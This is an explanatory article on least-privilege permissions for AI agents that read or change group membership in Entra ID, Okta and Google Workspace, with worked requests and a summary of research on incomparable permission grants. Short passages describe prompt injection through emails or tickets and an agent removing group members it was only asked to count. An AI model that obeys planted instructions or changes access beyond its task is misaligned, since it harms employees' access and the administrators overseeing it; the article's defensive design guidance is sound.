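# Limiting the permissions of AI agents that read and change group membership and application access

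## What a directory controls and what an agent's credential carries

A directory is the system in which an organisation records its users, groups and applications, and who may use what. Widely used directories include Microsoft Entra ID, Okta and Google Workspace. When an employee opens the expenses program or the customer database, that program usually relies on the directory to establish who they are and whether to let them in. Somebody has to keep adding people to groups and removing them as they join, change teams and leave. Companies now give parts of this work to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model decides what steps to take and carries them out by calling other software.

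To do its work, an agent needs a credential, which is a secret or token that proves its identity, and the rights that go with it. Whoever sets up the agent has to choose those rights. The job fails if the agent has too few, but if it has too many, a mistake in a small task can change access for the whole company. Choosing well takes some knowledge of how permissions work in a directory and how changes there affect access elsewhere.

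### Why a group is more than a list

On an administrator's screen a group looks like a list of names. What makes it powerful is whatever administrators have tied to it. Microsoft gives the example of a marketing department that needs five cloud applications. An administrator assigns one group to all five, and from then on anyone who joins the group gets the applications and anyone who leaves loses them, without anybody touching the applications themselves. (Only direct members count. If the marketing group contains a second group, Entra does not pass the applications on to the second group's members.)

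Licences work in much the same way. An administrator can attach a paid product such as Microsoft 365 to a group, and Entra then assigns a licence to each new member and removes it when the member leaves, usually within minutes, according to Microsoft. The company needs a licence for every unique member, so a careless addition can cost money as well as give someone access they shouldn't have.

A group can also confer an administrator role, which is a set of rights over the directory itself. If a company gives its helpdesk group the role that allows password resets, anyone who joins the group can reset passwords. Microsoft warns that if a group made its members user administrators, anyone who can edit the group could add themselves and gain that role. Entra therefore allows roles only on groups that an administrator marked for this purpose when creating them, and the ordinary permission to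 edit groups does not apply to those groups.

Okta and Google Workspace have the same arrangement under different names. According to Okta's *Groups*, some applications create, update, deactivate or delete people's accounts based on group membership, and for Salesforce the group can also determine a new account's role. In Google Workspace, an administrator can turn a service off for every department and back on for the members of an "access group". Google's *Customize service access using access groups* gives the example of turning YouTube off for the company but on for some people in Marketing and Sales. Administrators can also assign an administrator role to a whole Google group, which counts as one assignment however many members the group has, according to Google's *Assign specific admin roles*.

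Membership can also change without anyone editing the group. In Entra's dynamic groups, a rule selects members by their attributes, and Microsoft says the system adds or removes people when those attributes change. An agent that cannot edit groups but can correct a person's department may therefore still add that person to a group or remove them from it, and so change what they can access.

An invented company has 5,000 users and 800 groups in its directory. Its AI agent has to report the number of members in a group called Finance-Reports, which has 40 members and gives them access to one application. The company may later want the agent to add or remove members of that group too. A second group, All-Staff, contains all 5,000 users.

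All-Staff has a real counterpart in Okta's built-in Everyone group, which every user joins automatically and nobody can delete or rename. Okta advises against assigning applications to Everyone because doing so can give many people access they do not need. Adding the wrong person to Finance-Reports opens one application to one person, while assigning that application to All-Staff opens it to 4,960 more people. The larger change takes a program almost no extra effort, since it only puts a different group's identifier into the request.

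### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent wants the list of members of Finance-Reports, and the company uses Entra. Programs reach Entra through Microsoft Graph, a web interface to Microsoft's cloud services. Before anything else, somebody registers the agent with Microsoft's identity platform, the service that issues tokens. Microsoft's *Authentication and authorization basics* lists what registration settles. The agent gets an identifier, and it gets a way of proving itself: a secret string, a certificate, or an arrangement by which Entra trusts proof of identity from another system. (Entra also has a special type of principal for AI agents, the agent identity, to which administrators cannot give certain high-risk permissions. A principal is anything that can hold rights in a directory, whether a person, a program or an agent.)

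After that, a request goes like this:

1. The agent presents its secret or certificate to the identity platform and asks for an access token.
2. The platform checks the proof and returns a token. The token contains "claims", which are details about the agent and its permissions, and also about the signed-in user if there is one.
3. The agent sends a web request to Microsoft Graph. The request names an operation (read) and an object (the member list of Finance-Reports), and the token travels with it in a header.
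4. The directory checks whether the agent's rights include this operation, and whether they extend to this particular group.
5. If both hold, the directory returns the list. Otherwise it refuses.

All the limiting happens in the fourth step, which has two halves. One concerns the kind of operation. A permission is a named right to perform a set of operations, and Microsoft builds the name from up to three parts, which are the resource, the operation and a constraint. In GroupMember.Read.All, the resource is group membership and the operation is reading. The constraint, "All", extends the right to the whole directory, so in the invented company it covers 800 groups although the task concerns one. Microsoft compares Application.ReadWrite.All, which lets a program manage every application in the organisation, with Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy, which covers only the applications that the program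 created or owns.

The other half of the check is object scope, meaning the particular groups, users or applications on which the holder of a right may use it. In Entra, each administrator role assignment links a principal, a role and the set of objects the role applies to. In Microsoft's example, an administrator can give one colleague a role over all applications and another the same role over a single expenses application. When a call relies on a role, Entra either reads the caller's roles from the token or looks up the role assignments that apply to the object, then checks whether any of them includes the requested action.

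The word "scope" has two meanings here. OAuth, the protocol behind these tokens, uses it for what Microsoft mostly calls a permission, while the pages on Entra roles use it for the set of objects. "The agent has a narrow scope" can therefore mean that the agent may do few things, or that it may do many things to few groups. This section uses "permission" for the first meaning and "object scope" for the second.

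A credential's grant is the set of permissions it holds. Judging a credential by its grant can be misleading, because some permissions let their holder acquire further rights and eventually reach more than the grant lists.

### Acting for a user and acting alone

The same permission can let an agent do very different things depending on whether the agent is acting for a user. In delegated access, the agent acts for a signed-in user and can do only what both the user's rights and the agent's permissions allow. In app-only access, the agent acts under its own identity, with no user present.

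Microsoft usually illustrates the difference between delegated and app-only permissions with Files.Read.All. If an application holds it as a delegated permission and acts for a user named Tom, the application can read the files that Tom can already open, including those he owns and those colleagues have shared with him or his groups. If it holds the permission in the app-only form, it can read any file in the organisation.

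The delegated rule is an intersection in the mathematical sense. Write U for everything the user may do, as a set of pairs of an operation and an object, and A for everything the agent's permissions cover. Then

- in delegated access, the agent can do U ∩ A;
- in app-only access, the agent can do A.

Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* applies the rule to User.ReadWrite.All, which nominally lets an application read and update every profile in the organisation. With delegated access, an agent acting for an ordinary employee can update only that employee's profile, while one acting for an administrator with sufficient rights can update everyone's. With app-only access, the agent can update everyone's profile, whoever it is working for.

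The following table shows the rule's results for the invented company, assuming that none of the 800 groups grants an administrator role and that administrators edit all of them by hand in the directory.

| Who has signed in | What the agent's permission covers | Groups whose members the agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of Finance-Reports, who manages no other group | Changing the members of any group | Finance-Reports |
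| An administrator who manages all groups | Changing the members of any group | All 800 |
| The same administrator | Reading the members of any group | None |
| Nobody (app-only) | Changing the members of any group | All 800 |

The second and fourth rows give the same result. Delegated access, which people often treat as the safe option, usually is safe for an agent that serves ordinary employees, because their U is small. But the people most likely to want help with directory work are IT administrators, whose U is close to the whole directory. When one of them is signed in, the intersection limits the agent only as much as A does, so the agent's own permissions need to be chosen carefully in both modes.

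The task often determines which access mode is possible. The agent can act for a finance manager who occasionally asks for the count. If the count has to arrive every night without a user present, app-only access is the usual choice, and Microsoft recommends it for such background work. App-only access also has stricter approval rules. Users can consent to some delegated permissions for their own data, but only a Privileged Role Administrator or Global Administrator can approve app-only permissions for Microsoft Graph.

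An access token usually expires after about an hour, but an agent with delegated access can also obtain a long-lived refresh token and exchange it for new access tokens. The agent can therefore keep acting for a signed-in user well after that user has stopped paying attention. It can still do only what both its own permissions and the user's allow, but the user is no longer there to notice something odd.

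### Least privilege

The usual rule for choosing among credentials is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is one of eight design principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The main reason they gave is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer privileged programs to interfere with one another, and fewer to examine when somebody suspects misuse. Levchenko (2017) still taught the principle from the original page in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security.

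In the example, the agent only has to report a number, so it needs the right to read and no right to change anything. The company expects to want changes later, but that does not justify granting the right to make them now, even if granting both together would be convenient. Microsoft described in July 2026 how this tends to go wrong. A team gives an agent a broad reading role because that is quick. When the work grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds, the team grants wider access than it intended and moves on.

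Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is that the system should check every access to every object. They were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the rights might have changed since. An access token is such a remembered result. If the agent fetches a token at ten o'clock and an administrator withdraws a permission five minutes later, the agent may still be able to use that permission until the token expires at about eleven.

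All of this applied to ordinary programs long before language models. Agents make it more pressing, partly because they make mistakes that a fixed script does not. A script that counts the members of Finance-Reports does only that, but an agent given the same task may decide that two members look out of date and remove them. Microsoft warns that agents chain actions across systems without a person approving each step.

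Agents can also be steered by prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a support ticket, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) treats this as a way round authorisation, since it lets the writer of the text use rights meant only for the agent's user.

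Speed also makes an agent's mistakes harder to catch. A person who removes 40 people from a group by hand has a chance to notice at each removal that it is the wrong group. An agent can send the same 40 requests in seconds, and every one may pass the directory's checks.

Telling the agent to access only Finance-Reports does not limit the rights its credential carries. The directory checks each request against those rights, regardless of how the agent came to make it. Microsoft lists reliance on such instructions among the common mistakes. Surapani and colleagues make a related point when they separate authentication from authorisation: a valid token establishes who is calling, but not whether the right person allowed this action for this task.

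If the agent in the example has only read permission, a planted instruction to empty Finance-Reports fails at the fourth step, and the 40 members keep their access to the application. The agent could still report a wrong number or give data it can read to someone who should not have it.

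## Which permission is enough to read a group's member count

The agent's first job is to report how many members Finance-Reports has, which is 40. Entra, Okta and Google Workspace each have a request that returns a group's size without listing its members. But in all three directories, the smallest documented permission for that request also lets the agent see who the members are.

### The request in Entra

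In Entra the agent sends this request to Microsoft Graph, with the identifier of Finance-Reports in place of `{id}`:

```
GET /groups/{id}/members/$count
ConsistencyLevel: eventual
```

The second line is a header, a setting sent with the request. "Eventual" means the answer may come from an index that lags behind the directory. The reply is plain text and contains only a number. In Microsoft's example it is 893, and for Finance-Reports it would be 40.

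Microsoft lists the permissions that allow each Graph request and marks the least privileged one. For reading a group's member count, that is GroupMember.Read.All, for both delegated and app-only access. Four broader permissions also work: Group.Read.All, Directory.Read.All, GroupMember.ReadWrite.All and Group.ReadWrite.All. The last two also allow changes.

In delegated access, the signed-in user also needs the right to read the group's members. Microsoft's list of users with this right includes group owners, several kinds of administrator and ordinary employees, whom Entra calls "Member" users. Because so many users have it, delegated access gives weaker protection. An agent acting for the owner of Finance-Reports can change the members of only that group, but it can read the member lists of many groups that the owner has no connection to.

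The agent could also fetch the list of members and count them itself, which takes the same permission but is easier to get wrong. Entra returns 100 members per page by default and at most 999. Finance-Reports fits on one page. For All-Staff, an agent that counted only the first default page would report 100 members instead of 5,000, and even with the largest pages it would need six requests. The count request also keeps the members' identifiers out of the agent's working text, so the agent cannot repeat them by accident, although its credential still allows it to fetch them.

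### GroupMember.Read.All and the larger reading permissions

GroupMember.Read.All is enough on its own to read a group's identifier, name, owners and members, including members of nested groups. It grants less than Group.Read.All and doesn't need to be combined with it, although its name sounds like an add-on for reading members. *Understanding How Graph Permissions for Groups Work*, an Office 365 for IT Pros article for Microsoft 365 administrators, explains that Group.Read.All already includes members and owners, so an app that holds it gains nothing from GroupMember.Read.All.

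Group.Read.All also gives access to the group's contents. A Microsoft 365 group comes with a SharePoint site for files, a mailbox for conversations, a calendar and sometimes a team in Microsoft Teams. The article includes commands that use the delegated form of Group.Read.All to read a conversation from a group's mailbox and then retrieve the files in the group's document library. The app-only form applies to every group in the organisation, but it does not give access to group calendars. Plans in Microsoft Planner need a separate permission.

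With app-only Group.Read.All, the invented company's agent could therefore read the files and conversations of every Microsoft 365 group among the 800, although it only needs to report that Finance-Reports has 40 members. This is true even if Finance-Reports has no mailbox or files, since the permission covers the groups that do. The agent would have more data to leak and, because other people wrote the conversations, more exposure to prompt injection.

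Directory.Read.All lets a program read users, applications and other objects in the directory as well as groups. Developers sometimes choose it because it makes every field appear in the replies. Microsoft designed Graph to make this unnecessary. A program with a smaller permission still gets a reply, with the fields it may not read left empty.

### Why members come back without names

Suppose the agent has only GroupMember.Read.All and asks for the list of members instead of the count. Entra returns 40 entries, each with an identifier and a type such as "user", and leaves the other fields blank. This is because Graph checks permissions separately for each type of object. The agent may read which accounts belong to Finance-Reports, but not the user records that contain people's names and email addresses.

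In the reply shown in Office 365 for IT Pros, every member appears as a user with no name and an empty list of phone numbers. Names and email addresses appear once an administrator adds User.ReadBasic.All. Someone who mistakes the blanks for a fault may well add that permission, although the count works without it.

Under Microsoft's rule for member lists, users' job titles and mobile numbers come back empty unless the app also has permission to read users. Merill's *GroupMember.Read.All*, a page from a reference on Graph permissions, lists users and devices, with properties that include job titles and mobile numbers, among the objects that an app with this permission can access. Someone reading that page could easily conclude that the permission alone lets the agent read 5,000 phone numbers.

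Identifiers protect people's privacy only partly, though. An account has the same identifier in every group, and the agent can read the groups' names, so it can work out that one account belongs to Finance-Reports, a group for a planned office closure and the group that runs payroll. Anyone who can match that identifier to a name then knows that the person belongs to all three.

### One number and 800 member lists

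The task needs only one group's member count, 40, which takes one request to read, but app-only GroupMember.Read.All covers all 800 groups. If each of the 5,000 users belongs to ten groups on average, the directory holds 50,000 memberships. An agent could copy them all with about 850 requests, which is a small job for a program. It would need one request for each group, plus at most 50 more for groups with over 999 members, because 50,000 memberships fill only about 50 pages of 999.

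How much this matters depends on the company. Ordinary employees can already look up the members of most groups, so the agent can see little that they can't. But the agent might follow an emailed instruction to go through 800 groups, which an employee is unlikely to do. Full membership lists would also help an attacker, since they show which accounts belong to the groups with the most access.

Microsoft documents no permission that lets an agent read a group's member count without also letting it read the list of members. If that extra access is unacceptable, the company has to limit the credential to particular groups or put a small service in front of the directory that returns only the count.

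### Hidden membership

Entra can hide a group's members from people outside the group. To read hidden members, an app needs Member.Read.Hidden in addition to GroupMember.Read.All. An app without Member.Read.Hidden may get a wrong answer and no error message.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to List Hidden Group Memberships with the Graph* describes a test of an app with two permissions, Group.Read.All and User.Read.All, which together allow far more than a count needs. When the app requested the members of a group with hidden membership, it got an empty reply. The only sign that the group might have members was its visibility property, which was set to "HiddenMembership". After the app was given Member.Read.Hidden and reconnected, the same command returned six members.

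An agent with the app's original access would have reported that the group was empty. The test requested the list of members, not the count, but a count of zero is just as suspect. Whoever set up the agent should check the group's visibility setting before anyone acts on the number.

The author had missed the problem on a first attempt because they were signed in with an account that held the Exchange administrator role. In delegated access, that role makes hidden members visible, as do several others that Microsoft lists, including User Administrator and Teams Administrator. An administrator who tests the agent's request from their own account can therefore get the right number and still deploy an agent that gets the wrong one. The article recommends testing with an app's own credential, starting with the lowest permission that might work and adding to it only when the test fails.

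Directory.Read.All also reveals hidden members, but it lets the agent read the rest of the directory too. Member.Read.Hidden grants less access, but it still exposes member lists that someone deliberately hid. The members of Finance-Reports aren't hidden, so its agent should have neither permission.

### The request in Okta

Okta puts the count inside the group's record. The agent asks for one group and adds `expand=stats`:

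```
GET /api/v1/groups/{groupId}?expand=stats
```

The reply contains the group's name and other details, followed by a block of statistics in which `usersCount` gives the number of users (301 in Okta's sample). The agent should request the group by its identifier, as here, because a request without one returns statistics for a whole list of groups, which the task does not need.

The same block contains other useful fields. In *For Groups Rest APIs, parameter expand=app,stats not working as expected* (2023), a question on Okta's support forum, an Okta employee tried the request and got `usersCount`, `appsCount`, `groupPushMappingsCount` and `hasAdminPrivilege`. Okta's sample spells the second field `appCount`, so developers who rely on this field should check its name in a real reply. The number of applications and the administrator flag indicate how much power the group carries. For Finance-Reports,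 they should be 1 and false. If the flag is true, the company should find out why before it gives an agent any access to the membership.

In Okta, a credential needs the OAuth permission okta.groups.read to read a group's member count, and an app that acts in its own name also needs an administrator role. People often miss the role because Okta does not assign one to apps automatically. In *Okta Service App for access to Mgmt API*, a thread on Okta's developer forum, a programmer had given an app okta.groups.read and okta.users.read, but its request to look up a user's groups still failed with a 403 (forbidden) error. Someone suggested testing the app with the Super Admin role, which can do everything in the organisation, and the request then worked. The programmer asked whether this was too permissive and was advised to use a role with read access only, such as a custom one.

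A custom role is the better choice here too. It needs the right okta.groups.read, which has the same name as the OAuth permission. According to Okta's *Permissions*, the role's right lets the holder only read information about groups and their members, and an administrator can apply it to all groups or to one specific group.

Okta's ready-made roles grant more access. Twelve of the 13 listed in Okta's *Standard administrator roles and permissions* can view groups, but each also has other permissions. The Read-only Administrator cannot change anything, but it can read everything in the administration console. The Group Membership Administrator can be limited to chosen groups, but it can add and remove their members.

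In Okta, the permission that gives the agent the member count also lets it list the members. Entra returns only member identifiers, while the sample response in Okta's reference includes each member's profile, account status, last login and last password change. The agent can also list the applications assigned to the Okta group. It may therefore learn more about each member from Okta than from Entra, but an administrator can restrict the Okta role to Finance-Reports, which limits the exposure to 40 people instead of 5,000.

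### The request in Google Workspace

Google also keeps the count in the group's record, in a field called `directMembersCount`:

```
GET /admin/directory/v1/groups/{groupKey}
```

The `groupKey` can be the group's email address, so the agent does not have to look up an identifier first. The reply also contains the group's name, description and other addresses. Google sends the count as text, so a program has to convert it to a number before doing arithmetic or sorting groups by size, because "5000" comes before "60" in alphabetical order.

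Google accepts three permissions for this request. The smallest is admin.directory.group.readonly, which covers reading groups. The list doesn't include admin.directory.group.member.readonly, a separate permission for reading members. An agent can therefore get the count with permission to read groups but not members.

Google's permission to read groups also works for reading members, so it doesn't separate the count from the members any more than Entra does. Google's *Method: members.list*, the reference for the request that lists a group's members, includes admin.directory.group.readonly among the permissions that the request accepts. Withholding the member permission therefore doesn't hide the names from an agent that has the group permission.

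The company could instead grant only the permission to read members. The agent would then have to fetch the member list and count the entries, at no more than 200 per request, or 25 requests for a list of 5,000. This credential is narrower in that it cannot open the groups' records, but the agent has to handle every member's details to get one number, and it can undercount if it stops before the last page. For a group of 40, either choice is defensible. Reading `directMembersCount` is simpler and keeps members' details out of the agent's text.

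As in Okta, the credential needs an administrator role as well as the OAuth permission. Google's *Admin SDK API . groups* gives Super Admin and Groups Admin as examples of suitable roles, but both allow far more than reading a member count requires. Google's *Setting up the Groups API* shows how to give the Group Administrator role to a service account, Google's type of account for programs. It notes that the account can then access the domain's groups and no other resource, but this is still too broad because it includes creating groups and adding users to them.

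Google offers narrower roles than Group Administrator. It has a ready-made Groups Reader role, and an administrator can build a custom role by selecting individual actions such as Read, according to Google's description of administrator privileges. The company should try one of these before using Group Administrator.

### How a correct count can mislead

Even with the right permission, an agent can return a correct but misleading member count, usually because the group contains other groups.

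Suppose one of the invented company's 800 groups is called Regional-Offices. It has three members, and each is itself a group: one with 2,400 people, one with 1,500 and one with 900. Nobody is in more than one of them. The ordinary count request returns 3, because it counts direct members only. To look inside the nested groups, the agent uses `transitiveMembers`, which Microsoft documents with the same minimum permission, GroupMember.Read.All. Four requests give four different answers:

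| Request, after `/groups/{id}/` | What it counts | Answer for Regional-Offices |
|---|---|---|
| `members/$count` | Direct members of any kind | 3 |
| `members/microsoft.graph.user/$count` | Direct members that are users | 0 |
| `transitiveMembers/$count` | Members of any kind, at every level | 4,803 |
| `transitiveMembers/microsoft.graph.user?$count=true` | Users at every level | 4,800 |

The third answer is three too high because it counts the nested groups as well as the people. The last request gives the number of people but also returns the first page of users. Adding `$top=1` limits that page to one entry.

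The right count depends on what the company wants to find out. If an administrator assigns an application to Regional-Offices, only direct members get it, so none of the 4,800 people do, and the right count is 0. For anything that does reach nested members, the right count is 4,800. The simplest request returns 3, which is probably not the number anyone wants.

This problem does not arise in Okta, where groups can contain only users. The security company SpecterOps says Okta flattens nested groups when it imports them from Active Directory, Microsoft's older directory for company networks. A group with three direct members in Active Directory can therefore have thousands in Okta, and both counts are correct.

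In Google Workspace, `directMembersCount` leaves out the members of child groups. The agent can find them by requesting the member list with `includeDerivedMembership=true`, which requires no permission beyond the one it already has for reading the count.

A Google group can also have many more people than listed members. Google's *Add all your organization's users to a group* explains that an administrator can add the entire organisation as a single member called "All members in the organization". In the invented company, a group with two individually listed managers and this entry would list three members but contain 5,000 people, including suspended users. The administration console does not offer this option for security groups, which Google intends for controlling access to sensitive information.

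Dustin (2017), in *Enumerate all members of a group*, ran into this problem when trying to list a group's members with a command-line tool. Most entries had an email address and the class "user", but one was a nine-character code with the class "customer". Google uses the member type CUSTOMER to represent all users in the organisation. An agent that finds such an entry should report that the group contains everyone in the organisation, whatever the member count is.

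An Entra group can also contain members that aren't people, such as devices, outside contacts and service principals, which are the identities that programs use. Counting only users excludes these, but it probably still includes Entra's new user accounts for AI agents, because they are a subtype of the ordinary user account. Microsoft also reports a fault in the current version of Graph, v1.0, that leaves service principals out of a group's member list. If the company wants to know whether any programs belong to Finance-Reports, it should use `/groups/{id}?$expand=members`, one of the workarounds Microsoft suggests.

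Finally, the count may be out of date, because the index behind Entra's count request can lag. If an administrator removes two people from Finance-Reports and the agent requests the count immediately afterwards, it may still get 40. This hardly matters for a nightly report, but it matters a good deal if the agent uses the count to check whether a change has worked, or as a safeguard before making one. The plain member list does not require that index, so for a group of 40 the agent can fetch the list and count it when it needs a fresher answer. Microsoft warns that reading a recently changed group can involve delays too, so a single immediate check is weak evidence of whether a change has worked.

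Okta gives a similar warning about searching for groups, which is another reason to request Finance-Reports by its identifier. If Okta imports a group from another directory, a person removed from the group there may remain in Okta's count until the next import.

It helps if the agent reports what it counted and when, for example "40 direct members, all of them users, at 02:00". Unlike "Finance-Reports has 40 people", this makes clear that the agent did not look inside nested groups.

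### The three directories side by side

| | Microsoft Entra ID | Okta | Google Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | `GET /groups/{id}/members/$count` with `ConsistencyLevel: eventual` | `GET /api/v1/groups/{groupId}?expand=stats` | `GET /admin/directory/v1/groups/{groupKey}` |
| Where the number is | The whole reply | `usersCount` in the group's statistics | `directMembersCount` in the group's record |
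| Smallest documented permission | GroupMember.Read.All | okta.groups.read | admin.directory.group.readonly |
| Administrator role for an agent acting alone | None | Custom role with okta.groups.read | Groups Reader or a custom role with Read only, if the request works with it |
| What else the permission opens | Names, owners and members of all groups, with members as bare identifiers | Members' details and assigned applications, for the groups the role covers | Group records and member lists |
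| What the number can hide | People in nested groups, hidden members, recent changes | Changes not yet imported from another directory | People in child groups, or the whole organisation as one member |
| How to find the missing people | `transitiveMembers`; Member.Read.Hidden for hidden members | Check the source directory | List members with `includeDerivedMembership=true` and look for the type CUSTOMER |

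## Comparing permissions that would all do the job

Five permissions let an agent read a group's member count in Entra, and GroupMember.Read.All is the easy choice because the other four allow more. The choice is harder when two permissions would each do the job and each allows something the other doesn't. One might let the agent read most of the directory but change nothing, while the other allows only a few operations but includes changes. In that case, the approver can't decide just by looking for the least privileged permission.

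Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives a method for finding these cases and counts how often they occur in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish.

### Comparing grants by what they allow

The method disregards the names of permissions and any ratings that vendors give them. For a permission s, M(s) is the set of operations that s allows. A grant F is a set of permissions, and its footprint A(F) contains every operation that the holder can call directly:

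A(F) = the union of M(s) over all s in F

A task T is also a set of operations. Then

- F is sufficient for T if T ⊆ A(F), so that the grant covers everything in the task;
- F is no larger than G if A(F) ⊆ A(G);
- F is a minimal sufficient grant if it is sufficient and no other sufficient grant has a smaller footprint inside A(F).

Two grants are incomparable if each allows something that the other does not. The number of permissions in a grant doesn't affect the comparison, so a grant of three narrow permissions can be smaller than a grant of one broad permission.

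Suppose the invented company's directory had only five operations and four permissions, with made-up names:

| Permission | 1. Read a group's member count | 2. List its members | 3. Change its members | 4. See which applications it opens | 5. Assign an application to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupReader | Yes | Yes | | | |
| GroupEditor | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| DirectoryReader | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |
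| AppAssigner | | | | Yes | Yes |

If the agent only has to read the member count, T = {1}. GroupReader, GroupEditor and DirectoryReader are all sufficient, but GroupReader's footprint, {1, 2}, is contained in each of the other two. GroupReader is therefore the unique minimum, and choosing it involves no trade-off.

If the agent has to see which applications a group gives access to, T = {4}. DirectoryReader, with the footprint {1, 2, 4}, and AppAssigner, with {4, 5}, are both sufficient and minimal. They are incomparable because only DirectoryReader can list members and only AppAssigner can give a whole group access to an application. AppAssigner allows fewer operations, but most administrators would probably be more nervous about giving it to an agent.

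Adding operations to the task can make the choice easier. If the agent needs both the count and the applications, T = {1, 4}, and DirectoryReader is enough on its own. The alternative, GroupReader together with AppAssigner, gives {1, 2, 4, 5}, which is everything DirectoryReader allows plus one more operation, so DirectoryReader is now the unique minimum.

T has to list operations because a goal such as "find out how many members the group has" is too vague. In Google Workspace, the two ways of getting that number accept different permissions, so the company has to decide which one the agent will use before comparing permissions.

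### How often there is no single smallest grant

Google publishes a machine-readable description of each of its web interfaces, listing the permissions that allow each operation. Any one of the listed permissions is enough. Xu collected 517 of these descriptions, covering 23,852 operations, and found that 46% of the operations accept more than one permission. Microsoft publishes a similar file for Graph, which lists 919 permissions and the endpoints each one gives access to, where an endpoint is a web address combined with a type of request, such as reading or creating.

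Neither company publishes a list of the tasks that programs perform, so Xu generated tasks from the structure of the tables. For Google, a task was all the operations on one kind of resource, provided there were 2 to 25 operations. For Graph, it was a group of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses begin the same way. A program then computed every minimal sufficient grant for each task.

| Tables and type of access | Tasks | Tasks with no unique minimum |
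|---|---|---|
| Graph, delegated access with work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, app-only access | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, delegated access with personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, operations on one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

The row for personal accounts is based on too few tasks to be very informative, and it has little relevance to a company directory. Random combinations of two, three or five Google operations gave rates of 3.4% to 4.0%, so Google's low figure does not depend much on how Xu grouped the operations. Xu attributes the difference between the two companies to Google's finer permissions for each service.

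The share of an agent's real tasks in Entra that have this problem could be higher or lower than 30%, because agents may mostly perform a few common operations with an obvious smallest permission, or may often need unusual combinations. The same choices also recur across tasks. In delegated access, the 147 Graph tasks without a unique minimum involve only 51 different sets of competing grants. Still, the problem is common enough in Microsoft's tables that an approver should check for it.

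Grants that would all do the same job can differ greatly in how many endpoints they open. In half of the 51 sets of competing grants, the widest grant opens at least 3.6 times as many endpoints as the narrowest, and in 27.5% of the sets it opens more than ten times as many. For editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one minimal grant covers 6 operations and another covers 265.

The usual advice to look for a smaller permission can miss a suitable alternative that isn't contained in the current one. Microsoft calls a permission "reducible" if a lower-privileged counterpart would still let the application do its work. An approver could check a grant covering 265 operations, find no smaller permission inside it and conclude that nothing needs changing.

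Xu points out that a vendor could remove any of these conflicts by adding a permission that covers only the operations the competing grants share. In the toy table, this permission would only allow seeing which applications a group gives access to. Such a permission would often make sense to offer when a broad permission in one area conflicts with a finer one that spans several. The vendor may have little reason to add one if the grants reach into unrelated services.

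### Two permissions at the same privilege level

Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilegeLevel from 1 to 4, but this often doesn't help an approver choose between grants because their levels are the same. Among pairs of incomparable minimal grants, 67.4% had the same level for delegated access and 74.4% for app-only access, the two main types. Xu gave a grant with several permissions the level of its highest one.

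A tie is not exactly wrong when neither grant contains the other. But about 61% of comparable pairs from the same tasks also had the same level, even though one grant in each of those pairs is narrower, and the level doesn't show which. When Xu counted each distinct pair once, comparable and incomparable pairs tied at nearly the same rate. So the level's main weakness is that four steps are too few to separate most pairs of either kind.

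Google publishes no such levels. Xu tried a five-step scale based on the type and name of each operation, and 90.7% to 98.7% of Google's incomparable pairs tied. On Graph, a version using only the type of web request produced a similar share of ties, 89% to 92%. The ties therefore come mostly from the crude scale and are weak evidence about Google's permissions.

The paper's main example concerns the records that let an application act for signed-in users. Microsoft calls such a record a delegated permission grant. Suppose an agent with app-only access has to list these records and create new ones. Two permissions are minimal and sufficient:

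- Directory.ReadWrite.All, which opens 355 endpoints;
- DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, which opens 11.

DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All and Directory.ReadWrite.All are both at level 4. They count as incomparable only for the technical reason that at least one of the 11 endpoints is not among the 355. Few approvers would struggle to choose between them. Microsoft's reference for creating these records lists DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All as the least privileged permission and Directory.ReadWrite.All as a higher one. Xu did not use Microsoft's recommendations, so some of the cases counted as having no unique minimum do have an official answer.

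For an agent that only has to list the records, Microsoft's *List oauth2PermissionGrants (delegated permission grants)* instead gives Directory.Read.All as the least privileged permission and puts DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All among the higher ones. The choice resembles the one between DirectoryReader and AppAssigner in the toy table. Directory.Read.All lets the agent read far more but doesn't let it create anything. This ranking treats the power to make changes as worse than broad reading, which is reasonable for many companies, but a company whose main worry is leaked data might decide differently.

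DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All also looks safer than it is because it covers few endpoints. One request can authorise an application to act for a single user or, as in Microsoft's example, for all users, which would be 5,000 people in the invented company. The limits of delegated access would still apply to the application, but Microsoft warns that permissions granted by a program take effect immediately, without review or confirmation. A footprint includes only direct calls, so rights that the agent could gain through further steps need a separate calculation.

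Microsoft lists both permissions among those it blocks for Entra's agent identities, so an agent with one of these identities does not face this choice. The block does not apply to an agent that uses an ordinary application registration.

Microsoft also records whether a permission needs an administrator's consent, which can help when competing grants have the same level. In delegated access, the competing grants differed on this requirement in 148 pairs, and 90 of those pairs had equal levels.

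### Four ways to measure the risk

When neither footprint contains the other, an approver can still compare what the grants put at risk. Xu used four measures: how many operations a grant allows, how many of them change something, how many services it reaches, and whether it reaches any administrative functions. For Graph, Xu counted resource areas, such as users, groups and device management, as services.

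At least two of the measures rank the two grants in opposite orders in 28.7% of the incomparable pairs from Google's resource tasks, 23.4% of those for delegated access to Graph, and 15.7% of those for app-only access.

| Task | Minimal grant | Operations allowed | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading project details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service | bigquery | 286 | 144 |
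| The same | cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 |
| Managing application registrations in Entra | Application.ReadWrite.All | 243 | 153 |
| The same | AppRegistration.Create with Directory.Read.All | 297 | 20 |

In both tasks, the grant with fewer operations allows more changes. One permission is called read-only but allows 61 changes by Xu's count, which seems odd. Xu inferred changes from the type of web request and excluded requests whose names suggest reading, but the count may still include some that change nothing. When Xu instead counted every request except the standard type for reading as a change, the share of Google pairs with conflicting rankings was 29.3%, almost the same as before.

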